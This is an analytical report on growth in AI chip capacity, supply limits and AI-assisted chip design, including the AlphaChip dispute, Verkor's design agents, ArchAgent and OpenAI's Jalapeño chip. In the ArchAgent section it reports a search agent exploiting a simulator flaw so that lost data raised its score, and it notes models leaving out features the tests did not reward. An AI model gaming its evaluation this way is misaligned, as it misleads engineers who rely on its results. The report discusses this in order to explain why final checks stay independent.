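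By this measure, the capacity of all the AI chips sold to date grew 4.6 times in a year, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1, while their 8-bit arithmetic speed grew 2.6 times. The first growth factor is nearly 1.8 times the second because the newer chips are better suited to running agents. Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra supplied about 73% of the capacity for agents but only half of the peak arithmetic speed. One GB300 provides eight times the capacity of an H200.

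The index models one kind of work and assumes ideal software. When Epoch AI checked it with Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput. This shortfall doesn't affect the growth rate if older chips fall short by the same proportion, but it does if software for the newest systems is less mature.

Epoch AI expects the capacity to run AI agents to grow more slowly. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much of this capacity as those sold a year earlier, which is less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock. The next hardware improvement is also smaller: in Epoch AI's model, Rubin has only about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300.

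### Nvidia's yearly releases as a test

Nvidia used to release a new chip generation about every two years and now releases one about every year. In Epoch AI's sales data, the first H100s appear in the third quarter of 2022 and the first B200s (Blackwell) 27 months later, in the fourth quarter of 2024. The GB300 appears two quarters after the B200, and Rubin followed in August 2026, about 15 months after the GB300. But the GB300 was an upgrade of Blackwell, so the interval between entirely new architectures fell only from 27 months to 21.

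The gain per release has fallen too. The GB300's eightfold advantage over the H200 took at most 33 months, counting from the first Hopper sales, or at least 2.1 times a year. Rubin's gain of 2.2 times took 15 months, or about 1.9 times a year. On this evidence, the yearly rate of improvement has not gone up.

This is only one comparison, and Blackwell may be a poor baseline for judging Rubin. The move from 8 linked GPUs to 72 would have made Blackwell's gain unusually large on any schedule, and Nvidia could not easily repeat that move a year later. The comparison also leaves out price, and Epoch AI's figures for performance per dollar end before Rubin went on sale. For performance per dollar to have kept growing by a factor of 1.49 a year since the first Blackwell sales, Rubin would have to offer about 1.5 times as much as the GB300.

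Nvidia says that a Rubin rack delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of a GB300 rack when each user receives 160 tokens per second, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 2.2 times per GPU. The speed requirement probably explains most of the gap. If a GB300 rack can serve very few users at that speed, the ratio becomes very large, even though the difference at lower speeds may be modest. Nvidia's figure may be relevant to customers who need fast agents, but it is a poor guide to the growth of compute in general.

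Total market sales don't show whether yearly chip releases speed up the growth of AI compute. The computing power sold grew about 6 times a year in 2023, before releases became yearly, and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Demand after the launch of ChatGPT explains the early surge better than any release schedule. Epoch AI also sees weak signs of a further slowdown, but this may be only a lull before Rubin, since Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July 2026.

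### Shortages of packaging and memory

Companies can only install as many chips as their suppliers can make. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the main shortage in late 2024 and early 2025 was in packaging, but it has since moved. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon were using nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity during that period. TSMC expanded this capacity quickly. The estimates Epoch AI uses put it at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025.

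Memory then became the component in shortest supply, and Epoch AI expects it to remain so through 2027. The three HBM makers have effectively sold all they can produce. Major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines and lithography machines at SK Hynix. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion within two quarters of 2026. The company attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts.

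Processor wafers have been easier to get. The four designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic production in 2025, so they could outbid the makers of phones and PCs. Outbidding them will become harder as Rubin and other AI chips take up more of the 3-nanometre supply.

Rental prices are evidence that there are too few chips. According to Observer, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that customers renewing contracts for old Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. Rents for the B300 had risen by more than 60% since its introduction. Nvidia has an interest in making its chips look scarce, but if buyers were mainly waiting for better designs, rents would probably be falling.

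New chip generations still matter when components are scarce, because a better chip can get more out of the same supply. A B300 needs about twice as much HBM as an H200, so a fixed supply of memory is enough for only half as many B300s. But each B300 has eight times the capacity for agents, so the total capacity would still be nearly four times as high. Designers can also save the most money on memory. HBM rose from 52% to 63% of the cost of AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while logic dies stayed at 13–14%, according to Epoch AI. Even a design tool that halved the size of the logic circuits would save only about 7% of the component cost.

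### Power, construction and finance

Electricity limits compute in a similar way. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest data centre's power capacity has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every 7 months. Those are annual growth factors of 2.3 and 3.3, so computing capacity per watt at the largest sites grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. OpenAI had a similar gain. It tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, and more efficient hardware raised the growth in compute to roughly fourfold. If the power supply stopped growing, compute could still grow by about a third each year as companies replaced old chips with new ones.

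Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, measures how many coding agents a system can support per megawatt while meeting a minimum speed for each agent. Nvidia reports that the GB300 supports up to 20 times as many agents as the H200 on this test. That exceeds the eightfold gain per GPU in Epoch AI's index, probably because the speed requirement greatly reduces the number of agents that small groups of older chips can support.

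Building a data centre can take as long as designing a chip. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, counting from when satellite images or permits show that work on the land has begun until the site can draw one gigawatt. This excludes planning before construction. Epoch AI's figures for individual sites range from 1 to 3.6 years, and the shortest is xAI's own projection for Colossus 2.

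A site where construction begins in January 2027 would typically reach a gigawatt in early 2029. If its chips take two to three years to develop, their architects have to start between early 2026 and early 2027. Cutting a year from chip development could let the site open with a newer design, but it would not open any sooner. Long construction times do not by themselves prevent fast growth, because companies can build many sites at once, just as they can run many chip projects at once. Quartz (2026) reports that five sites of a gigawatt or more were due to come online in 2026, each run by a different large cloud company.

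Building in parallel requires money in advance, and spending cannot grow 1.7 times a year indefinitely. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. In a later study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. If growth in chip spending slowed to 1.2 times a year while performance per dollar kept rising 1.49 times a year, the compute sold would grow about 1.8 times a year. Better chips would then account for more than two-thirds of the growth, and any delay in their arrival would matter more than it does now.

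## What automated design tools have sped up so far

Makers of AI-based design tools claim, often in the same sentence, that their tools improve the design, speed up a stage of the work, or shorten the whole project. A tool can do one of these without the others. For example, it may shrink a circuit by 10% without saving any time, or lay out a block in hours instead of weeks without shortening the project, because tape-out still has to wait for verification.

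The tools differ mainly in what they change and in how they find out whether a change has helped:

| Stage | What the tool changes | Feedback it receives | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Rules inside a performance simulator | Simulated speed | ArchAgent (Google and Berkeley) |
| RTL writing and verification | Circuit code and tests | Failed tests, timing reports | Design Conductor (Verkor), ChipStack (Cadence) |
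| Synthesis, placement and routing | Settings of the standard tools | Speed, power and area of the result | DSO.ai (Synopsys), Cerebrus (Cadence) |
| Floorplanning | Positions of large components | Estimated wire length and crowding | AlphaChip (Google) |

### How AlphaChip places components

AlphaChip is the best-known and most disputed of these tools. It decides where to place a chip's macros, which are large components such as memory arrays. A TPU consists of dozens of blocks, each of which can contain up to a few hundred macros among millions of small gates. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2020) presented the method as a way to shorten the design cycle so that chips would fit new AI models better.

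In reinforcement learning, a neural network tries actions, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher next time. AlphaChip treats the layout of a block as a game with one move per macro:

1. The state describes the layout so far: which macros already have positions, how the components connect, and which macro comes next. Large macros come first.
2. An action puts the next macro on one cell of a grid, typically about 30 cells by 30. The program rules out cells that are already too crowded.
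3. After the last macro, a simpler program places the small gates in a few thousand clusters. It treats their connections as springs that pull them together.
4. The reward is zero for every move except the last, when a single number scores the whole layout.

The version in Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, which appeared in the journal *Nature*, uses this score:

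reward = −wire length − 0.01 × congestion − 0.01 × density

Congestion measures how much the wires crowd the available routing space, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. The program estimates each wire's length as half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around its end points. For example, a wire that joins the grid points (2, 3), (5, 9) and (8, 4) spans six cells horizontally and six vertically, so its estimated length is 12 cells.

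All three terms are rough substitutes for what designers care about, the speed and power of the finished chip. A commercial tool can take up to 72 hours to evaluate one layout properly, and the network needs hundreds of thousands of layouts to learn from, so each score has to be computed within milliseconds. Learning is also slow because the network receives only one score, after hundreds of moves. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) proposes learning the reward from human experts' layouts instead.

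AlphaChip can train on old blocks before it lays out a new one. For the *Nature* paper, it trained for 48 hours on 20 blocks and then spent up to six hours on each new block. On five TPU blocks, the slowest path in its layouts missed the timing target by less than the slowest path in the engineers' layouts. Wire length and power were each lower on three of the blocks and slightly higher on two.

Google has used AlphaChip layouts in its TPUs. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) lists 10 in TPU v5e (taped out in August 2020), 15 in TPU v5p (September 2021) and 25 in Trillium (October 2022). The TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts, even after they scored better than its own experts' layouts. The Decoder reports that the AlphaChip layouts for v5e had wires 3.2% shorter than the human ones. In *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, Google DeepMind claims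 that the tool does in hours what takes people weeks or months, and that the chip company MediaTek has extended it for its own designs.

### The dispute over the *Nature* paper

Google never released the TPU blocks behind its main results, so outsiders cannot reproduce those results. Igor Markov, a specialist in chip layout, criticized Google's paper in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). Google's paper claimed a reduction from "days or weeks to hours" without explaining what work had taken days or weeks. Its six-hour figure left out 48 hours of pre-training and covered only the macros, whereas rival tools place every component. Markov also thought five blocks were too few to support claims about timing, which varies a lot between runs.

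His evidence came partly from an early study by Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues in San Diego, in which AlphaChip did worse than simulated annealing and commercial software. Simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, makes random changes to a layout, keeps the improvements, and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck.

Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego team had not tested their method as published. They said the team had skipped the practice phase, used a twentieth as many computing processes to gather training examples, stopped some training runs early, and chosen chips on old 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing processes. They also pointed out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and had not disclosed that he co-wrote one of the studies he reviewed. His article repeats allegations of research misconduct, which they deny.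 *Nature* investigated their paper, let it stand, and published an addendum in September 2024.

The San Diego team then ran the tests again in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023; revised late 2025). They started from the trained network Google had released, added designs in 7-nanometre technology, gathered examples with ten times as many processes as before, and trained for twice the recommended number of rounds. On the one test block Google has published, their copy of AlphaChip scored better than Google's reference run, which suggests they were using it correctly.

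The table gives their results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor, in the 7-nanometre version:

| Method | Running time (hours) | Wire length relative to AlphaChip | Total timing violations (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, with practice | 58 | – | 1,449 |
| Simulated annealing | 10 | −18% | 425 |
| RePlAce (academic software) | 0.2 | −24% | 590 |
| Cadence's macro placer | 0.7 | −31% | 240 |
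| Human experts | Under 12 | −27% | 357 |

BlackParrot was one of AlphaChip's worst cases. On a smaller processor called Ariane, AlphaChip had lower total timing violations than annealing and Cadence's placer, though its wires were longer. Annealing gave shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of the nine combinations of design and technology. Among good layouts of Ariane, the score that AlphaChip is trained to improve had almost no correlation with final timing and only a moderate one with wire length and power.

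Cadence's 2019 version already produced wires 13% shorter than AlphaChip's on Ariane, although its timing was somewhat worse. The gap in wire length is therefore not explained by commercial toolmakers learning from AlphaChip, a possibility that Goldie and colleagues had said makes comparisons with newer software unfair. In an internal blind comparison on 20 TPU blocks in May 2020, however, Google's engineers preferred AlphaChip to one commercial placer by 13 to 4 and to another by 15 to 1, with a few ties each time. Google says that software licences prevent it from publishing such comparisons in full.

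Both results could be right, because Google's network was trained on TPU blocks and may work better on them than on other processors. There is therefore some evidence that it produces better designs for Google's own chips, but little for anyone else's. Macro placement can take hours instead of weeks, but this did not require reinforcement learning on the public designs, where older software took less than two hours.

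Neither side has measured whether any project became shorter. Google's three tape-outs came 13 months apart, while the number of AlphaChip layouts rose from 10 to 25. The intervals did not get shorter, though they are weak evidence about development time. In the hypothetical 18-month schedule, verification continues for five months after floorplanning ends, so finishing the floorplan in a day would free engineers for other work but probably not lead to an earlier tape-out.

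### Tuning the standard tools

The programs for synthesis, placement and routing have many settings, such as how tightly to pack gates and how much effort to spend on slow paths. Engineers choose them from experience and by trial and error. Ten settings with three options each give 59,049 combinations, and one run on a large block can take a day.

Synopsys' DSO.ai and Cadence's Cerebrus automate this search. They start many runs in parallel, compare the speed, power and area of the results, and use machine learning to pick the settings for the next round. Unlike AlphaChip's reward, this feedback comes from the design tools themselves, so a good score is much more likely to mean a good layout, but each attempt takes far more computing time.

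In *Design Conductor 2.0*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe the same kind of search on a small scale. An AI agent from their company, Verkor, had to design a circuit that adds 32-bit numbers on an FPGA, with a target of 800 million cycles per second. The agent wrote scripts to try many combinations of tool settings, learned which strategies worked, and reached 896 million.

Tuning can improve a design and save engineers weeks of repeated runs, but it cannot change what the RTL describes. In the earlier example of a multiplier that missed its timing by 60 picoseconds, better settings might have recovered some of the shortfall, but adding the extra register meant changing the code. Evidence about whole projects comes mostly from suppliers. Synopsys' figures for Neuchips, for example, compare the project with a typical chip, not with the same chip designed without Synopsys' tools.

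### Agents that write and test circuits

Language models can change the code itself. A chip design agent writes RTL and simulates it. If the simulation fails, the agent reads the output, repairs the code and runs the test again.

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes this loop in detail. Verkor's agent started with a 219-word description of VerCore, a simple processor that uses the open RISC-V instruction set. The agent wrote a design proposal and reviewed it by working through cases such as two multiplications in a row. It then wrote each module together with its tests, ran small programs on the simulated processor, and compared every result with the output of Spike, an existing program that simulates a correct RISC-V processor.

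One of these comparisons failed at the third value that VerCore stored, which was wrong and had gone to the wrong register. The agent put the recorded signals into a table and traced them cycle by cycle. It found that a jump instruction should have made the processor skip the next instruction, but VerCore had already fetched that instruction and did not cancel it. After finding a cause like this, the agent proposes a repair, makes it and repeats the test. Once the programs pass, it uses the same loop to make the processor faster, working from timing reports instead of failed tests.

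After 12 hours, the agent had a complete layout that would run at 1.48 billion cycles per second by the tools' estimates, short of the 1.6 billion target. On a standard benchmark, VerCore scores about as well as a low-end Intel laptop processor from 2011. Nobody has manufactured it. Verkor tested the design only in simulation and used an academic 7-nanometre design kit that does not correspond to any factory's process. The core is also so small that, without its caches, about 300,000 copies would fit on the largest die a lithography machine can expose.

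The agent made mistakes that an experienced engineer would probably avoid. It sometimes treated RTL as ordinary software, whose lines run one after another, and once concluded that fewer lines of code would make a faster circuit. It used timing reports to correct such errors, but this took extra attempts. It also needed an exact specification. When the description didn't limit the average number of cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor.

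Some critics suspected that the models had seen public RISC-V designs during training. Krishna and colleagues reject the objection, and their second project is a better answer to it. Google announced TurboQuant, a method for compressing the KV cache, on 24 March 2026. By 7 May, Verkor had reported a circuit for it, VerTQ, and knew of no earlier hardware version to copy. The agent took about 80 hours to turn the published method into an FPGA layout. This result is more interesting for chips that have to keep up with changing models, because a new algorithm became a circuit design in about six weeks.

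VerTQ is still far from a product. Verkor estimates that it would take up 5.7 square millimetres in a 16-nanometre process, less than 1% of the largest possible die. The agent was instructed to leave out all error handling. Simulation was slow, so the only test that covered all 36 layers of a language model used a context of 64 tokens, while real conversations can run to many thousands. The agent also spent much of its effort on small numerical differences between the circuit and the software it was copying. Each could have been harmless rounding or a real fault, and at least one was real.

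Other groups have tested their designs on programmable chips called FPGAs. Architect Labs took its Redwood design to an FPGA prototype in under two weeks. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person set the goals and approved the work while agents developed a processor and tested it on an FPGA board. The project recorded 115 simulations, 40 FPGA layouts and 4 runs on the board, so the agents used the slowest and most realistic test least. Like emulation, an FPGA prototype tests a chip's logic but not its physical behaviour.

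These experiments support the claim that agents speed up this stage, at least for small designs, although none had human engineers do the same task for comparison. They depend on a reference against which designs can be checked automatically, such as the Spike simulator for RISC-V or the software version of TurboQuant. A new AI accelerator has no such reference until someone writes one from the specification, and if the specification is wrong, an agent can quickly produce a design that meets it anyway.

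Commercial suppliers are selling the same approach. Cadence's ChipStack agents write and check circuits. Verkor predicts that teams will be able to tape out the most complex designs in 3 to 6 months instead of 18 to 36. This prediction and Cognichip's promise of a tenfold cut are suppliers' expectations, not results from finished AI chips. Even if Verkor is right, adding the 14 months that Rubin took from tape-out to large-scale use gives a total of 17 to 20 months, because the stage that isn't shortened limits the overall speedup (Amdahl's law).

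### Searching for new architectural ideas

ArchAgent works earlier in the project, before any RTL is written. Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) used it to invent cache replacement policies. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, and the policy decides what to discard when it is full. Researchers have competed for years to design better policies, usually winning by 1–3%.

ArchAgent gives a language model the code of an existing policy, a description of the simulator and a 48-kilobyte limit on extra storage. The model proposes new code, and the simulator measures how many instructions the processor completes per cycle. The best versions become examples for the next round. In two days, ArchAgent found a policy for Google's data-centre programs that beat a simple baseline by 8.2%, compared with 2.9% for the best earlier policy. On an older, more thoroughly studied set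 of programs, it took 18 days to gain 0.9%. Gupta and colleagues estimate that it was three to five times as fast as the people who developed the earlier policies. *ArchAgent v2* (2026) extends the work to prefetching, which loads data before the processor requests it.

The search was fast, and the gains in simulated speed are real improvements to a design idea. But the policies exist only as simulator code for general-purpose processors, and people had to check by hand whether anyone could build them. One early policy seemed to beat the previous record by 3–4% because ArchAgent had exploited a flaw in the simulator. Data that skipped the cache on its way to memory disappeared, which saved the simulated processor a lot of work. The policy scored higher for losing this data because the simulator did not check whether programs still gave correct answers.

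Slow simulation also limits the search. A single realistic test can take more than 12 hours, and some multi-core tests take two to four days. Gupta and colleagues had to use short tests during the search and then retest the promising candidates at full length, and some of the gains disappeared in the longer tests.

### OpenAI's work with AMD

The strongest evidence from production chips appeared in November 2026, when OpenAI reported that one of its models had improved circuits in AMD's flagship GPU by up to 14% in power, performance and area. The model rewrote RTL that AMD's engineers had already optimised heavily. Synopsys tools checked that each new version behaved exactly like the old one and measured its speed, power and size. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it has sent for manufacturing and saved others for later chips. AMD also confirmed gains of less than 10% in important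 blocks of its next flagship CPU.

This supports the claim of a better design, because standard tools measured the improvements and a customer with a great deal to lose adopted some of them. Measurements on AMD's finished chips are still to come, though some earlier changes that OpenAI's models proposed for its own chip, Jalapeño, have worked in the manufactured chip. The 14% is also a maximum, and OpenAI does not give an average or explain how it combines power, performance and area into one percentage.

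OpenAI describes the AMD result as roughly a year of progress in less than five months, which would mean improving circuits at least 2.4 times as fast as before. This is a supplier's estimate for one stage of design, and OpenAI does not show how it estimated a normal year's progress. It also does not report that AMD will release a chip any earlier. AMD could use the improvements to sell a better GPU on the planned date. If a normal year of work on circuits brings a 14% gain, that work would explain at most about a third of the 49% annual growth in performance per dollar.

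OpenAI also tested successive models on two small open-source RISC-V processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex. In one task, a model had to make the existing RTL faster. In the other, it received written requirements and designed the core itself. The score is based on throughput:

throughput = instructions per cycle × cycles per second

Suppose a change raises a core's instructions per cycle from 0.50 to 0.60 but lowers its clock speed from 100 to 90 million cycles per second. Throughput then rises from 50 to 54 million instructions per second. OpenAI gives the best throughput it has seen for each core a score of 1.0, so if that best were 72 million, this design would score 0.75. A design that fails a correctness check, or is more than 16 times as large as the original core, scores zero. If eight out of ten runs scored 0.75 and two failed, the average would be 0.60.

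The evaluation covered 9,881 scored runs. At about 112,000 tokens per run, GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest model tested, had the highest average on both cores. All five models did better designing a core from requirements than improving the existing one. OpenAI suggests this is partly because a new design could leave out features, such as performance counters, that the tests did not reward.

The limit on area is very loose for work on AI chips, where designers repeat a circuit thousands of times and work hard for small savings. Clock speeds were estimated before layout, so they ignored much of the delay in the wires. OpenAI acknowledges these limitations and proposes stricter tests. The current evaluation is good evidence that newer models are better at designing small processors. Since it compares models by the tokens they use, it does not show how much time they would save an engineering team.

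### Why sign-off still uses standard tools

Every design in these experiments passed through conventional software. AlphaChip leaves the final placement, routing and timing analysis to commercial tools. Verkor's agent used an open-source layout program for VerCore, and OpenAI's model used Synopsys software to confirm that its circuits were equivalent to AMD's. Companies have good reasons to keep the final checks separate from the model that produced the design.

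An equivalence checker can prove that two circuits behave identically for every possible input. A language model can only estimate whether they do, and a 99% chance of being right about each circuit is not enough when a chip contains thousands of rewritten ones. A program that searches for high scores will also find faults in the scoring system, as happened with ArchAgent's vanishing data, so the final check should be one that the search has not been optimised against.

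Sign-off also has to follow the foundry's process design kit, which engineers use with tools that the foundry has approved. They need these tools to give the same result every time they check the same design. AlphaChip's results are not always repeatable. Cheng and colleagues ran it twice on the same machine with identical inputs, and it found a good layout once and failed completely the other time. Engineers can tolerate this in a tool that proposes layouts, because they can discard the failures, but not in a tool they use for sign-off.

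An agent that uses the standard design tools still has to wait for them to run. If it needs ten layouts in a row, each depending on the result of the last, and the tools take 72 hours to evaluate each one, the work takes 30 days however fast the agent writes code. More servers let it try more alternatives at once but do not shorten that sequence. OpenAI and Synopsys are training a model, GPT-Synopsys, to use design tools as experts do. Such a model could save time by choosing better experiments, so that it needs fewer of them.

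## OpenAI's Jalapeño chip as a test of a nine-month design

Jalapeño, OpenAI's inference chip for language models, is the best public test so far of whether AI can shorten a whole chip project. OpenAI developed it with Broadcom, and TSMC manufactures it on a 3-nanometre process. OpenAI used its own AI models throughout the project, from the first circuit code to the programs that run on the finished chip. According to Tom's Hardware, the package appears to hold one very large compute die, a smaller die for connections to other chips, and six HBM stacks. The nine months OpenAI advertises for the design cover only about a quarter of the time from the first architecture work to planned large-scale use.

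### The timeline

Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI had been building up a small chip team since at least mid-2023. *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), dates the start of design work to mid-2024 and gives about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out. Both dates could be right, because OpenAI's leaders talked to several chip start-ups before they approached Richard Ho, who now runs its hardware work.

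Ho and two colleagues presented the project in August 2026 at Hot Chips, an industry conference. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives their timeline as an architecture concept in late 2024, an RTL freeze in 2025 and a tape-out late that year. Shan and colleagues date the tape-out to November 2025 and say it covered the design of the whole package. Counting back nine months puts the start of RTL coding in about February 2025.

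The first chips came back from the foundry in May 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026). OpenAI published benchmarks on 25 August and planned to start deploying the chip by the end of the year. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* reports that the company expected only a limited number of systems in 2026. Shan and colleagues expect production to rise gradually during 2027, with most of the output at the end of that year.

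| From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First RTL, about February 2025 | Tape-out, November 2025 | 9 months |
| Architecture concept, late 2024 | Tape-out, November 2025 | About 12 months |
| First hiring and design work, mid-2024 | Tape-out, November 2025 | About 16 months |
| Architecture concept, late 2024 | First chips, May 2026 | Under 20 months |
| Architecture concept, late 2024 | Planned first deployment, end of 2026 | About 2 years |
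| Architecture concept, late 2024 | Most of the planned volume, late 2027 | About 3 years |

Jalapeño's development time is therefore about three years, or closer to three and a half counting from the first hiring. That is no shorter than the two to three years Vahdat gives for Google.

The work after tape-out was not unusually fast either. The first chips arrived about six months after tape-out, while published durations for masks, wafers, packaging and testing add up to three to five months. Late memory may be one reason, since Jalapeño uses HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, and its mass production slipped to early 2026. Nvidia sold its first Rubin racks ten months after the equivalent tape-out, which Shan and colleagues date to October 2025. OpenAI allowed about 13 months between tape-out and its first deployment.

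In December 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI was in talks to install about 300 megawatts of Jalapeño chips in one data centre, according to CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips*. Two racks holding a total of 128 chips draw roughly 160 kilowatts, so 300 megawatts would power about 240,000 chips if none of it went to cooling or other equipment.

### Conflicting dates and durations

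OpenAI has used "nine months" loosely. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the summary of its June announcement that it had developed the chip "from design to production in nine months", but further down the page it described the same period as "initial design to manufacturing tape-out". The first version is true only if production means handing the design to the foundry, because OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production in late August. "Initial design" is also vague, since the architecture concept came before the RTL. The clearest definition, given in the Hot Chips talk, is from initial RTL to tape-out.

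Nine months also passed between the tape-out and the August benchmarks. Shan and colleagues mention this interval too, but they once describe the test chips as "just 9 months into the program", which contradicts their own starting date. In *Inside OpenAI's First Chip*, Lorica (2026) told Ho that he had heard 9, 16 and 19 months for the time from start to tape-out. The 19 months probably run to the first chips instead, which would match Infobae's "under 20 months".

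In Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, Ho says that the team started "that work" in November 2025 and that the models improved enormously before tape-out. But if RTL coding had begun then and taken nine months, tape-out would have come in August 2026, three months after the first chips arrived. Ho may have meant November 2024, which matches the date of the architecture concept on OpenAI's timeline, or he may have confused the start date with the tape-out date.

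ServeTheHome also places "Codex running" in early 2026, before any chips had returned from manufacturing. OpenAI may have run its Codex model on an emulator or simulator first, or the article, which was written live during the talk, may have run separate dates together. By the June announcement, a Codex model was certainly running on engineering samples.

### What made the design fast

OpenAI's engineers wrote parts of the chip in XLS, an open-source tool from Google. XLS lets engineers describe a circuit in a language close to ordinary programming, then converts it into Verilog, the language on which SystemVerilog is based. Infobae reports that XLS worked well with language models, because engineers could ask a model to analyse, change or generate code and then check the result. XLS should also reduce the kind of error that Verkor's agent made when it treated RTL as ordinary software.

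Faster checking let the team leave the specification open for longer. OpenAI described a loop in which engineers simulated a workload, changed the RTL, measured the resulting circuit and used the results to revise the design. They made major changes up to the day of the RTL freeze.

Broadcom did most of the physical design and managed the manufacturing. It already supplied Google's TPUs, so it knew how to turn this kind of design into a layout. The announcement credits Broadcom's experience implementing chips as one reason for the speed. Ho has said OpenAI started from scratch, without a line of code to refer to, but this can describe only OpenAI's side of the project.

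The team was experienced too. Ho had worked on several generations of TPUs and on Anton, a series of specialised supercomputers, and had co-founded a company that made chip-verification tools, according to Optica's *Richard Ho*. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* notes that the chip's matrix units belong to the same broad family as Google's. OpenAI's new design team was therefore working on a familiar problem. The team averaged fewer than 100 people, although it is unclear whether that includes Broadcom's engineers.

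OpenAI also avoided features likely to cause delays, with HBM4 as the main exception. Ho said it chose not to stack dies or put optical links inside the package. It also chose AMD's established Turin chips over Nvidia's newer Vera for the CPUs that control the racks. In Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts*, Ho explains that OpenAI wanted to reduce risk and finish the design quickly, and that its partners already had some experience with Turin.

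### How much of the speed came from AI

Nobody designed the same chip without AI, so there is no direct way to measure how many months the models saved. Ho compares the nine months with an old baseline of 18 months to two years, but he doesn't say which design stage that baseline starts from. If it runs from architecture to tape-out, Jalapeño's comparable figure is about 12 months, and the saving is 6 to 12 months instead of 9 to 15. Some of that saving would have come from Broadcom, the team and the cautious design even without AI.

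Shan and colleagues think the schedule shows that AI accelerates chip design, though they also mention OpenAI's heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and strong engineers. The schedule alone doesn't show how much each factor contributed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that its models found circuit improvements that would have taken human designers weeks, according to Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*. Weeks are a small part of the gap between Jalapeño's schedule and Ho's baseline. OpenAI also credits AI with shorter verification and measurement loops, which could have saved much more time, but it has published no figures.

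The models available at the time were also much weaker than today's. OpenAI began with o3-mini in early 2025, about when RTL coding started. Ho said that the models had improved enormously by tape-out, and that the team was shocked by how much better Codex had become by May 2026, after the nine months had ended. The weakness of the early models makes it less likely that AI explains most of Jalapeño's speed, but a project starting now could gain more from AI.

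The evidence supports crediting AI with better circuits and at least some weeks of saved work, but not with halving the design time. OpenAI's second chip will be a better test because many of the same people will have designed it with stronger models, though the comparison will still be imperfect because the chips will differ.

### Smaller circuits and a second stepping

Sources differ on how much AI improved the circuits. Shan and colleagues report that it reduced the area of the vector unit by 8% and of the matrix unit by 10%. OpenAI later gave reductions of about 13% and 10%, counting only the foundry's library cells. Both pairs could be correct if such cells fill about 60% of the vector unit and nearly all of the matrix unit, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. All four reductions are OpenAI's own estimates.

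Individual circuits sometimes improved more. One redesigned multiplier used about 15% less cell area and produced its result in one clock cycle instead of two. An adder also shrank by about 15% without becoming slower, and ServeTheHome lists a 56% improvement for a 16-bit multiplier. The models did not find such large savings everywhere, so the average over a whole unit is lower. The saving over the whole chip must be smaller still, because the chip also contains memory and connections.

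The first version, A0, worked well enough for OpenAI to run all its published benchmarks on it. By late August a second stepping, B0, was already in the factory. Shan and colleagues say B0 improves performance per watt by roughly 25%, though this was presumably a projection, since the B0 chips were not finished. Tom's Hardware considers the gain closer to what a new generation would bring and suspects oversights in A0, which could have come from the engineers or the AI.

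A less critical possibility is that OpenAI taped out early on purpose, to learn from the first chips. In that case, the design work took longer than nine months. If OpenAI sent B0 to the foundry after A0 came back in May, 15 to 18 months passed between the first RTL and the second tape-out.

### The simulator and AI-written kernels

OpenAI built its own performance simulator, chilisim. Shan and colleagues report that its predictions are within 5% of measurements on real hardware. Such a simulator lets software teams compare kernels while the foundry is still making the chips. However, that accuracy was measured after the chips arrived, and OpenAI may have used measurements from A0 to adjust the simulator.

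Jalapeño requires carefully written kernels. Some run to about 3,000 lines, and they depend on fetching data from memory just before the cores use it. OpenAI designed the chip to give programmers detailed control over where data is stored and how it moves. Managing these details would be tedious for people but suits an AI that can try many versions. Engineers write kernels in Gluon, an OpenAI language for low-level chip programming. Early on, the engineers guided the AI models closely, but later versions of Codex required much less guidance.

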